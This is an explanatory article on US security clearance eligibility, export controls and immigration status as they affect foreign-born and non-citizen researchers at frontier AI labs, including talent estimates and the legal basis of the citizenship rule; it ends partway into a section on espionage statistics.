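# Foreign-born AI researchers and eligibility for US security clearances

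## Security clearances, immigration status and AI laboratories

A security clearance is a US government finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Only US citizens can hold one. This rule matters to the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because many of their researchers were born abroad and some are not citizens. The companies do not publish how many of their researchers are non-citizens.

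Birthplace, citizenship and clearance are separate matters that public argument often confuses. A foreign-born researcher is someone born outside the United States without US citizenship at birth. Those who have since become citizens are as eligible for a clearance as colleagues born in the United States. Non-citizens, also called foreign nationals, are ineligible however long they have lived in the country. Most citizens, wherever they were born, have no clearance because they have never had a job that required one.

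### Classified information and need-to-know

Information normally becomes classified when an authorized official decides that its disclosure would harm national security and marks it accordingly. There are three levels, which differ in the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. For companies, these definitions are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rulebook for contractors that handle classified material. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations.)

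Some categories of information carry controls beyond those of their classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, for example, concerns intelligence sources and methods. Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material used in them. Unlike the other categories, it includes all such data unless the government has removed it, so a fact about bomb design can be Restricted Data before any official has looked at it.

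To read classified information, a person with a clearance must have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the government and must need the information for a particular task. Whoever holds the information decides whether the person meets the second condition, known as need-to-know. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work is not entitled to read a Secret file about submarines.

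### How a company employee comes to be cleared

Neither a person nor a company can apply for a clearance independently. The process starts with a government need, usually a classified contract, which means any contract, license, agreement or grant that the company cannot perform without access to classified information. A government contracting office or another company that already has clearance then sponsors the company.

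The government examines the company first. The company must be organized under US law and operate in the United States, and the responsible agency must not find its degree of foreign ownership or control incompatible with the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat program must all be eligible for classified access. The agency may let the company's board formally exclude other directors and executives from classified matters, so one non-citizen on the board does not by itself disqualify a lab.

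Before employees can see anything classified, the company decides which of them need access to perform the contract and asks each for proof of citizenship. The employee fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and, where necessary, conduct interviews. The investigation standard is the same for Confidential and Secret access and more demanding for Top Secret. The agency then decides whether to grant eligibility, a step called adjudication, using government-wide guidelines known as SEAD 4. Vetting continues for as long as the person keeps the clearance.

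Under the manual, a contractor must limit its clearance requests to the minimum number of people the work requires, and may not use them to build up what the eCFR text calls a "cache of cleared employees". A lab that expects its research to become sensitive in two years therefore cannot clear three hundred researchers now as a precaution, even if all of them are citizens. It can, however, start the process for a candidate who has accepted a written offer, and the agency can grant temporary eligibility during the investigation. Both temporary and final eligibility are limited to citizens.

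### The ladder of immigration status

Researchers who come to the United States from abroad typically move through several legal statuses, often starting as students. Each new status makes their right to stay more secure, but they become eligible for a security clearance only when they become citizens.

| Status | What it means | Clearance possible? | Under ordinary export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
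| Temporary visa holder | May study or work for a limited period, often for one named employer | No | Foreign person |
| Permanent resident (green card) | May live and work in the country indefinitely | No | US person |
| Naturalized citizen | Became a citizen after birth | Yes | US person |
| Citizen by birth | Born in the United States, or abroad to American parents who meet certain conditions | Yes | US person |

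The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most cleared contractors. Its *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* states that people who are not US citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance." An LAA lets a non-citizen see specified classified information, Secret at most, for one program, but it is not a clearance.

"Yes" in the lower rows means only that the government will consider the person for a clearance. A naturalized citizen can prove citizenship with a naturalization certificate, just as someone born in the United States can with a birth certificate. Adjudicators may still ask about relatives, property or loyalties abroad, and they may ask the same questions of a citizen by birth who has spent a career overseas.

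Most of the confusion comes from the green card, which has no effect on a researcher's eligibility for a clearance. It does free her from depending on an employer's visa sponsorship, and in ordinary conversation people call her "legal" and "permanent" once she has one.

### Classification, export control and immigration law

Three bodies of law affect what a foreign-born researcher may do at an American lab, and each sets different limits.

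The executive order behind classification law covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It distinguishes between people by citizenship.

Export controls apply even to unclassified technology that a private company developed with its own money. The Commerce Department administers the rules for commercial and dual-use items, and the State Department administers those for military items. The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company lets a foreign person in its San Francisco office read controlled source code, it has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country and may need a license. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum count as US persons under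 these rules, not as foreign persons.

Immigration law determines who may enter the United States, stay, work and eventually become a citizen. It does not directly govern access to classified information or controlled technology, but it determines how a person can obtain the residency or citizenship that such access usually requires.

If a researcher born in China joins a lab on a temporary visa, the lab may need an export license before it can give her access to controlled technology. Once she gets a green card, the ordinary export rules treat her as a US person, and the lab can share the same technology with her without a license. It still cannot sponsor her for a clearance until she naturalizes, and then only if a classified contract requires her to have one.

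The mismatch appears even within the contractors' manual, which defines a "U.S. person" to include permanent residents and a "foreign national" as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States. A permanent resident is therefore both. A company that limits a project to "US persons" may well be including people who could never see the project's classified material.

Permission under one body of law does not carry over to another. A company that wants a limited access authorization for a non-citizen must first obtain an export license or a written decision from a disclosure official. DCSA warns that the authorization cannot serve as permission to export. Export controls can also bar people from unclassified AI work, as the Commerce Department briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

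### What frontier labs do that needs a clearance

The largest category of classified work at AI companies is putting finished models onto the military's classified networks. In May 2026 the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) announced agreements for this with eight companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included as an AI developer because it now includes xAI, which makes the Grok models, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Several of the others mainly supply chips or cloud computing.

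The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Impact Level 6 handles Secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson said at the time that some of the listed companies were already on contract and others were still settling details.

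In 2024, Anthropic described itself as the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and the Department of Defense then disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute had nothing to do with the citizenship of Anthropic's staff. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the department's move of classified AI work to other vendors at about 90 percent complete in September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

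OpenAI has given the clearest description of the roles involved in such a deployment, though it has not said how many people fill them. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company committed to providing cleared engineers who work alongside the government's users, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.) OpenAI also runs and updates the safety software around the model. Clearances are therefore needed not only by sales and technical support staff but also by some of the specialists who understand how a model can go wrong. The lab has to send someone else if the best person for that job is a non-citizen.

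Classified evaluations are a second category, and less is known about them. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, a tester has to know the correct answer, which may be Restricted Data. In an October 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration told the Department of Energy to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which government and industry would evaluate frontier models together. The administration had not released the framework by October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists who has access to it as one of the unknowns. There is no public information on how much of the testing is classified or how many lab employees take part.

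Nearly everything else frontier labs do is unclassified, so for now the citizenship rule keeps non-citizens out of only a small part of their work. The labs design, train and test their models in ordinary commercial offices, and the military receives the result as a commercial product. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also unclassified. They are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, since anyone who copies them has the model, and a lab may guard them closely. But they are not classified merely because a model is powerful or because a copy of it runs on a secret network. Even work for the Pentagon is often unclassified. Its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026 and runs outside the classified networks.

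### What would change if development itself were classified

Reuters reported in December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, was considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The fear is that AI will find weaknesses in the encryption that protects banking and communications. Two anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. One of them said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it.

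This would differ from the Pentagon agreements. Clearance requirements usually come with a government contract and have rarely restricted theoretical science. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA had a binding rule in mind, or who would enforce one. If the plan went ahead, labs would have to seek exemptions or confine the research to Americans. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

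Some proposals would give the government a much larger role in AI labs. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. The policy institute RAND has studied seven existing security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemicals, as possible models for AI, but it warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and harm American competitiveness.

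The effect on non-citizens depends on the form such measures take. If the government classified frontier AI development, the citizenship rule for clearances would apply automatically, and a non-citizen who had helped build a model could immediately lose access to it. With clearance-like vetting, an employer can weigh someone's foreign contacts and finances without requiring citizenship. A proposal in Just Security would have labs scale their checks to each person's access and borrow from the SEAD 4 guidelines for the few who could move raw model weights. Either approach would affect a large share of the workforce, since by one estimate roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though that figure does not separate out non-citizens.

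Policymakers and labs have three main options. They can staff sensitive work with citizens alone. They can help non-citizen researchers naturalize sooner, so that they become eligible for clearances in the ordinary way. Or they can divide the work so that cleared citizens handle the classified part and their non-citizen colleagues work only on the unclassified part.

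## How many frontier AI researchers are foreign-born or not citizens

No public source shows how many researchers at the frontier labs are non-citizens. Several groups have estimated that around two-thirds of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or studied abroad. But these groups counted prolific authors and conference speakers rather than lab employees, and none recorded citizenship.

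### The 70 percent estimate

The most quoted figure, 70 percent foreign-born or foreign-educated, comes from *Voices of Innovation*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in July 2023.

CSET used AI papers that people at US institutions published between 2010 and 2021 to list the 100 researchers with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of her papers have at least 40 citations each.) Many people appeared on more than one list, which left 217 names. CSET searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for signs of a foreign background and found them for 152 people. Fifty of these seemed to come from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

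"Foreign-born or foreign-educated" is a wider category than "foreign-born" because it includes people such as someone born in Ohio who took a master's degree at Oxford. But CSET left out anyone whose background was unclear, so some foreign-born researchers are probably missing. CSET made no claim about anyone's immigration status.

The 217 researchers also differ from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities during the period, and most were over 45. CSET thinks most of the immigrants among them arrived before 2010. People who came that early have had time to become citizens, so many of the 152 may already be eligible for clearances. The 100 most-cited researchers are a closer match to lab staff, since 61 of them worked in industry. Sixty-nine of the 100 had a foreign background, almost the same share as in the whole group.

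CSET checked where people worked in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 70 percent figure predates the hiring boom that followed. Just Security dates the figure to July 2023, which is only the publication date.

### Conference authors by country of first degree

MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute, instead studied people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submitted papers in 2022, so MacroPolo treated these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field. It assigned each researcher to the country where they earned their first university degree.

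MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2022 authors with those of 2019. Worldwide, the share with first degrees from China rose from 29 to 47 percent. The table shows only authors working at US institutions. The numbers come from a MacroPolo chart transcribed in Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China*, and they match the totals in MacroPolo's own text.

| Country of first degree | Share at US institutions, 2019 | Share at US institutions, 2022 |
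|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 37% |
| China | 27% | 38% |
| India | 11% | 7% |
| Europe | 11% | 6% |
| Canada | 3% | 2% |
| Others | 17% | 10% |

By this measure, 63 percent of top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2022 had a foreign first degree, down from 69 percent in 2019.

These shares are based on the country of each researcher's first degree, though Asia Business Daily describes them as "nationality". MacroPolo encouraged this mistake by calling people who worked outside the country of their first degree "foreign nationals". The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and a worse one to citizenship. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China and went to high school in Nanjing, but he took his first degree at Berkeley,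 so MacroPolo's method would count him as American. The same method would classify a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese even if she had been a US citizen for ten years.

After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. They applied the same method to NeurIPS 2025, using AI tools to help cover more than 10,000 of its 25,677 authors. Of these, 57 percent had first degrees from China and 13 percent from the United States, while 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. The Economist separately counted researchers at the same conference and found that half had started out in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

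Carnegie's figures allow a rough update of the share with foreign first degrees. If 13 percent of the authors had American first degrees and 89 percent of those stayed to work in the United States, they made up a little under 12 percent of the sample, while all US-based authors made up 34 percent. About a third of US-based authors therefore had an American first degree and about two-thirds had a foreign one, much the same as in 2022.

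Small changes between editions mean little. Carnegie reports that the China-educated share of US-based researchers rose by four points after 2022, but its 2022 figures differ slightly from the earlier ones. It places 46 percent of that year's authors in the United States, compared with 42 percent in the original study. None of the editions includes lab researchers who do not publish.

### A version of the tracker to avoid

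A "Version 3.0" of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* is also online, and people working on AI policy have relied on it. It reports that 38 percent of top researchers earned their first degrees in China, and that 72 percent of that group work in the United States and only 11 percent in China.

The original team almost certainly did not produce these numbers. When MacroPolo closed, it announced that its website would carry no new work, yet the new version appeared at the same address. The site's home page gives 47 percent where the tracker gives 38. One of its articles, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, is dated June 2020 but cites results from a 2024 conference.

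The new version also contradicts the real data. It puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China in 2019 at 16 percent, but the original study found 37 percent. For 2025, Carnegie found 69 percent. Just Security repeated the 38 and 72 percent figures in 2026, and so did Myers's *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*. The error matters for policy because the false numbers would lead readers to think that most of China's best researchers end up in America, when most now stay in China.

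### New graduates and those who stay

International students earned almost 60 percent of the AI-related doctorates from American universities over the past decade. Myers takes that figure from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which counted 154 degree subjects as relevant to AI, including many in engineering. These students are non-citizens, nearly all on temporary visas, so those who join AI labs are likely to be ineligible for clearances when they start work.

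Most foreign-born graduates stay in the United States long enough for their immigration status to change. In an earlier study, CSET found that 91 percent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. In another survey, about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates from top American AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once they could.

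*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's original NeurIPS 2019 sample of 675 who had first degrees from China and worked or studied at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. The 87 comprised 41 company employees, 40 professors, and 6 people finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

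This is good evidence that Chinese researchers who were established in the United States by 2019 did not leave in large numbers, despite years of visa trouble and political suspicion. But it covers only 100 people, none of whom arrived later, and Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that fewer Chinese researchers now come to the United States. They also did not record immigration status. Some of the 87 must be citizens by now, but others will still be waiting, since getting a green card can take years and naturalization usually takes years more.

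### What is known about named labs

The best-known figure for a single lab comes from Meta. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers joining the company's new Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo described in Metz and Tan's New York Times article, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The 11 were star recruits, not a sample of Meta's researchers, and any of them may have become a US citizen.

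Half of the people on a leaked list of the Meta lab's early members came from China, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). The article also cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 15 percent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is less than half the share MacroPolo found among US-based conference authors in 2022. Either OpenAI employs relatively fewer graduates of Chinese universities than the research community does, or its credits include many engineers and other staff who do not write conference papers. In both cases, it would be a mistake to apply the conference figures directly to a lab.

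Visa records are public but incomplete. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers, for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of those people will have since left the company or received green cards, and not all of them are researchers. The number also omits permanent residents, people on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability and recent graduates working on student visas. Meta had about 6,300 approvals in 2025, but that total covers the entire company, so it can't be used to estimate the makeup of its AI lab.

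When Anthropic filed the documents for its stock market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that immigration restrictions could make hiring harder and that the government might single out its staff for visa action. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing gives no number of affected employees.

The labs have some of this information. Every US employer must have new employees state on a federal form, the I-9, whether they are citizens, permanent residents or other non-citizens with permission to work. The form records a person's status at hiring, so a lab may not know that a permanent resident has since become a citizen.

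Counts of company founders are also common in this debate. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration, found that 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes' 2025 list of top AI startups, or 60 percent, had at least one immigrant founder, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms*. India was the most common country of origin, with nine founders, followed by China with eight. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that CSET found immigrant founders at 66 percent of 50 companies on the 2019 list.

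A company counts as immigrant-founded if at least one of its founders is an immigrant. OpenAI is on the list partly because of Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, became a US citizen in 2002 and left OpenAI's board in 2018. The founder counts are evidence that immigrants matter to American AI, but they give almost no information about who works in the labs today or how many of them are citizens.

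### A hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers

In place of real staff data, the example below uses a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers to show how many people the citizenship rule might affect. Its numbers are round and do not describe any actual company.

We first assume that 600 of the 1,000 are foreign-born and the other 400 are citizens by birth. The 60 percent share is slightly below the 63 to 70 percent in the studies of authors, because the GPT-5 credits suggest that labs may employ fewer foreign graduates than those studies imply.

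The example also assumes that a third of the foreign-born researchers, 200 people, have naturalized. No dataset supports this or any other fraction. The share would be higher in a lab full of people like CSET's senior professors and lower in one that hires mostly new graduates. The remaining 400 are non-citizens, split equally between permanent residents and temporary visa holders, again without data.

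The last assumption is that 160 of the 400 non-citizens (40 percent) come from China, 80 from India, 100 from close allies (the other NATO countries, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea) and 60 from everywhere else. China's share of researchers with a foreign background was about 33 percent in CSET's study and 60 percent in MacroPolo's 2022 data. India's share is higher here than in either study because Indians face the longest green card queues and so tend to remain non-citizens longer. For the same reason, most of the Indians in the example are on temporary visas.

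| Status | Total | Close allies | India | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens by birth | 400 | – | – | – | – |
| Naturalized citizens | 200 | – | – | – | – |
| Permanent residents | 200 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Temporary visa holders | 200 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| **All non-citizens** | **400** | **100** | **80** | **160** | **60** |

In this lab 400 people, or 40 percent, cannot hold a clearance. Reading "60 percent foreign-born" as "60 percent ineligible" would wrongly exclude the 200 naturalized citizens. Ordinary export rules affect fewer people, because only the 200 visa holders count as foreign persons.

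The ineligible share depends on two numbers:

ineligible share = foreign-born share × (1 − naturalized fraction)

The naturalized fraction is the share of foreign-born staff who have become citizens. In the example, the noncitizen share of all staff is 0.60 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.40. The next table shows this share for other values.

| Naturalized fraction of foreign-born staff | 50% foreign-born | 60% foreign-born | 70% foreign-born |
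|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| One-third | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| One-half | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Two-thirds | 17% | 20% | 23% |

Depending on the assumptions, the citizenship rule could exclude from a sixth to more than half of the lab. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what fraction of the foreign-born researchers have naturalized, a figure nobody has published. With 600 foreign-born researchers, raising that fraction from one-fifth to two-thirds cuts the ineligible share from 48 to 20 percent. The foreign-born share matters less: with a third naturalized, raising it from 50 to 70 percent increases the ineligible share from 33 to 47 percent. Better counts of where researchers studied would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

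If a lab grows quickly, its ineligible share can also rise even as some of its researchers become citizens. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers, 400 of them non-citizens, hires 200 more straight from American doctoral programs, and 60 percent of the new hires are international students on temporary visas. The lab then has 520 non-citizens among 1,200 researchers, or 43 percent. Forty of them would have to naturalize to bring the share back to 40 percent.

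## Why US law reserves clearances for citizens

One sentence in a presidential order bars the 400 non-citizens in the hypothetical lab from holding clearances. The statute that called for the order does not mention citizenship, so a president could change the rule without approval from Congress.

### The 1995 order and the law behind it

Section 3.1(b) of *Executive Order 12968* (1995) limits eligibility for clearances to employees who are US citizens, have been appropriately investigated, and have a history that indicates loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment. They must also show "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion", and officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The order counts contractors' staff as employees, so it covers an AI researcher whose company has a classified contract. Its standing exception for non-citizens is the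 limited access authorization.

The next paragraph of the order forbids discrimination by national origin, which protects a naturalized citizen born in Iran. The order still excludes an Iranian citizen with a green card, because the exclusion is based on her current citizenship rather than her birthplace.

Congress had told the president to issue such an order in October 1994, eight months after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer born in Wisconsin who had sold secrets to Moscow. The statute gave the president 180 days, a deadline Clinton missed by almost four months. It required background investigations, employees' consent to searches of their financial and travel records, and a chance to respond before losing access. It does not require citizenship, and even the requirement for an investigation applies "except as may be permitted by the President".

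### Earlier practice and later amendments

The main test in the 1994 statute and the 1995 order goes back to President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953, under which officials could grant a clearance only when it was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Both later documents use almost the same words. Officials apply that standard to individuals, and a non-citizen could in principle meet it. Other orders of the early 1950s left it to agency heads to protect the classified information they held, and a 1960 order set procedures for contractors' staff.

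*Standards for access to classified information*, a Defense Department regulation from the 1980s in the Code of Federal Regulations, begins, "Only U.S. citizens shall be granted a personnel security clearance." It then allows exceptions for compelling reasons, such as special expertise. A 1995 executive order applied a citizenship requirement across the whole executive branch.

The contractors' manual applies the rule to private companies. The Defense Department codified the manual as a regulation only in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). Companies must make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that might require classified access. However, the manual does not limit the power of government agencies to give access to individuals they choose themselves, so the order and the disclosure rules would determine whether an agency could show a secret to a particular foreign scientist.

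A 2008 order amended the 1995 order to add continuous checks on people who already have access, but left the sentence on citizenship unchanged. The eCFR text of the manual, current to July 17, 2026, still cites the 1995 order as part of its authority and still treats access for non-citizens as a rare exception.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own rules. Congress itself set the basic conditions for access to Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Before a contractor's employee can see Restricted Data, the government must investigate the person's character, associations and loyalty, and find that access will not endanger the common defense and security. The Act's section on these checks has no citizenship test either, but the Act lets the government share Restricted Data with other countries only under formal agreements. The contractors' manual is stricter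 and does not allow a limited access authorization to cover Restricted Data.

If a president deleted the citizenship sentence from the 1995 order, the Atomic Energy Act would still apply. A non-citizen hired to check whether an AI model reveals nuclear weapon designs would have to meet the Act's conditions as well as those of whatever replaced the order.

### *Egan* and who could change the rule

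Courts rarely interfere with decisions about clearances. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington state that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions for assault and gun offenses, some of which he had left off his application, and a history of drinking problems. He lost his job because every position there was sensitive. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

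Justice Blackmun wrote in the opinion that the president's authority to control classified information comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Nobody has a right to a clearance. A denial is a prediction, not a judgment of someone's character, and it can rest on facts unrelated to anything the person has done, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

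The case did not involve citizenship. Its reasoning would support a president who let non-citizens hold clearances as much as one who excluded them.

*Egan* is also weaker authority for exclusive presidential power than many people suppose, because the dispute was about the meaning of a statute. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions that discussed the case and found that they often misread it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). Blackmun described courts as reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress sometimes does, as in 2008, when it barred agencies from granting clearances to people who use illegal drugs.

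A president could change the citizenship rule by amending section 3.1(b) with a new order, perhaps to make permanent residents from allied countries eligible. Congress could also write the citizenship requirement into law or relax it, though a president who objected to clearing non-citizens would probably invoke *Egan*. The Defense Department cannot change the rule alone, because a more permissive contractors' manual would conflict with the existing order.

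A researcher is unlikely to change the citizenship rule by suing. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, an FBI employee lost his clearance after failing three polygraph examinations and then lost his job. He argued that the bureau had acted partly because of his race and national origin. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* barred it from reviewing his constitutional and civil rights claims. Naturalized citizens may therefore find it hard to enforce in court Executive Order 12968's promise not to discriminate by national origin.

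### Allegiance

The order gives no reason for excluding non-citizens, but its other terms suggest several, most obviously allegiance. Naturalized citizens have sworn to support the Constitution and renounced allegiance to other states. Permanent residents don't have to do either, however long they have lived in the country. The government does trust some of them with other duties, such as serving in the armed forces.

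Officials cannot tell whether a person who swears an oath of allegiance means it. Manuel Rocha, a Colombian-born American diplomat, turned out in 2023 to have spied for Cuba for decades. Cuban intelligence seems to have recruited him before he naturalized in his late twenties, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *The Rocha Spy Case*. The Center, which favors less immigration, uses the case to raise concerns about some 25 million naturalized Americans, many of them from countries that it says still claim their allegiance. It gives India as one example, but Indian law ends the citizenship of people who voluntarily acquire another.

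Dual nationals are eligible for clearances, and the order leaves adjudicators to decide whether the second nationality matters. It therefore does not require undivided legal allegiance, which would exclude all dual nationals, including people who were born American and inherited a second nationality from a parent.

Being born in the United States does not guarantee loyalty to it either. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years because they believed in its revolution. Ben-Ami Kadish was born in Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine. While working as an engineer for the US Army, he let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his own basement.

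### Compulsion by another state

A foreign government may also force people to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, the usual example today, requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its wording covers a Chinese citizen at an American lab, even if she has a green card.

Naturalization changes a Chinese-born researcher's legal position. China does not recognize dual nationality, and its nationality law automatically ends the citizenship of people who settle abroad and voluntarily become citizens elsewhere. A Chinese-born American therefore no longer has the duties that China's intelligence law places on citizens. For China, at least, the US citizenship rule separates people who have those duties from people who don't.

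A security service does not need a statute to threaten a researcher's parents in Shanghai, and the threat works just as well if the researcher has an American passport. Some other countries do not even formally release emigrants from their citizenship. Iran treats Iranian-Americans as Iranians only, so a dual national who visits family in Tehran is about as exposed as an Iranian with US permanent residence would be. The Chinese law shows what officials in Beijing may demand, but it is not evidence of how often they press researchers abroad or how often those researchers comply.

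Adjudicators weigh this risk case by case for citizens. Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations list as a possible concern close relatives who "are not citizens of the United States or may be subject to duress". Adjudicators could assess permanent residents the same way, but the order gives them almost no occasion to.

Coercion seems to be rare among known American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a Defense Department study of 209 cases, lists it among the motives of seven people who began spying before 1980 and four who began later. It was not the main motive for any of those four. This is weak evidence about non-citizens, because all 209 were Americans and adjudicators may have denied clearances to the applicants most vulnerable to coercion.

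### Checking a life abroad

Investigators can do little to check employment history or court records in China, Russia or Iran, and asking the authorities there might alert a hostile intelligence service. This makes a forged degree or an undisclosed military job harder to detect than in the United States, where investigators can call a former employer or request records from a court.

The difficulty of checking foreign records is a good reason to be careful with recent arrivals, but it depends on where people have lived, not on which passport they hold. A citizen by birth who spent the past 15 years in Beijing can apply for a clearance, while a permanent resident who came to the United States at 18 and is now 35 cannot, even though only the permanent resident has a long American record. Naturalization adds years of residence and another government review, but it does not make old foreign records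 easier to check.

The difficulty exists even among people who have passed the citizenship test. The Washington Times (2008) reported on 11 Americans, four of them naturalized, whose spying began after 2000. Nine of the 11 held clearances, and three of those nine had concealed parts of their past, invented identities or used false documents when they applied.

### Legal reach over people who leave

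A non-citizen who learns a secret can return home, where US prosecutors may be unable to reach him. Many countries refuse to extradite their own nationals, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Deportation is a weak deterrent, since a spy may want to return to the country that recruited him.

While they remain in the United States, though, citizens and non-citizens can be imprisoned under the same espionage laws. Citizens can also flee. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer who spied for Cuba, moved to Sweden in 2002 and stayed there, where she could not be extradited. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer born in New Mexico, escaped to the Soviet Union. A dual national may find fleeing easier, because his second country has to admit him and may refuse to extradite him.

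The government can also ask a court to revoke the citizenship of naturalized citizens, but not citizens by birth, if they obtained it unlawfully, as the Justice Department is doing with Rocha. The Trump administration wants to use this power far more often, though legal protections may hinder this, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *From Last Resort to Intimidating Enforcement Tool*. Revoking citizenship is of little use against someone who has already left the US for good.

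These reasons justify caution about many non-citizens, especially recent arrivals with close family in hostile states, but they do not show that every non-citizen is a greater risk than every citizen. The best defense of a flat rule may be administrative, because citizenship is easy to verify and the rule spares the government from investigating thousands of hard cases. However, the rule also excludes some people who would pose less risk than some citizens who receive clearances.

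### Statistics on known spies

The two main public datasets cannot show whether non-citizens are more likely than citizens to commit espionage, because neither compares the two groups. A large difference would be a good argument for the rule, even if no one could fully explain it.

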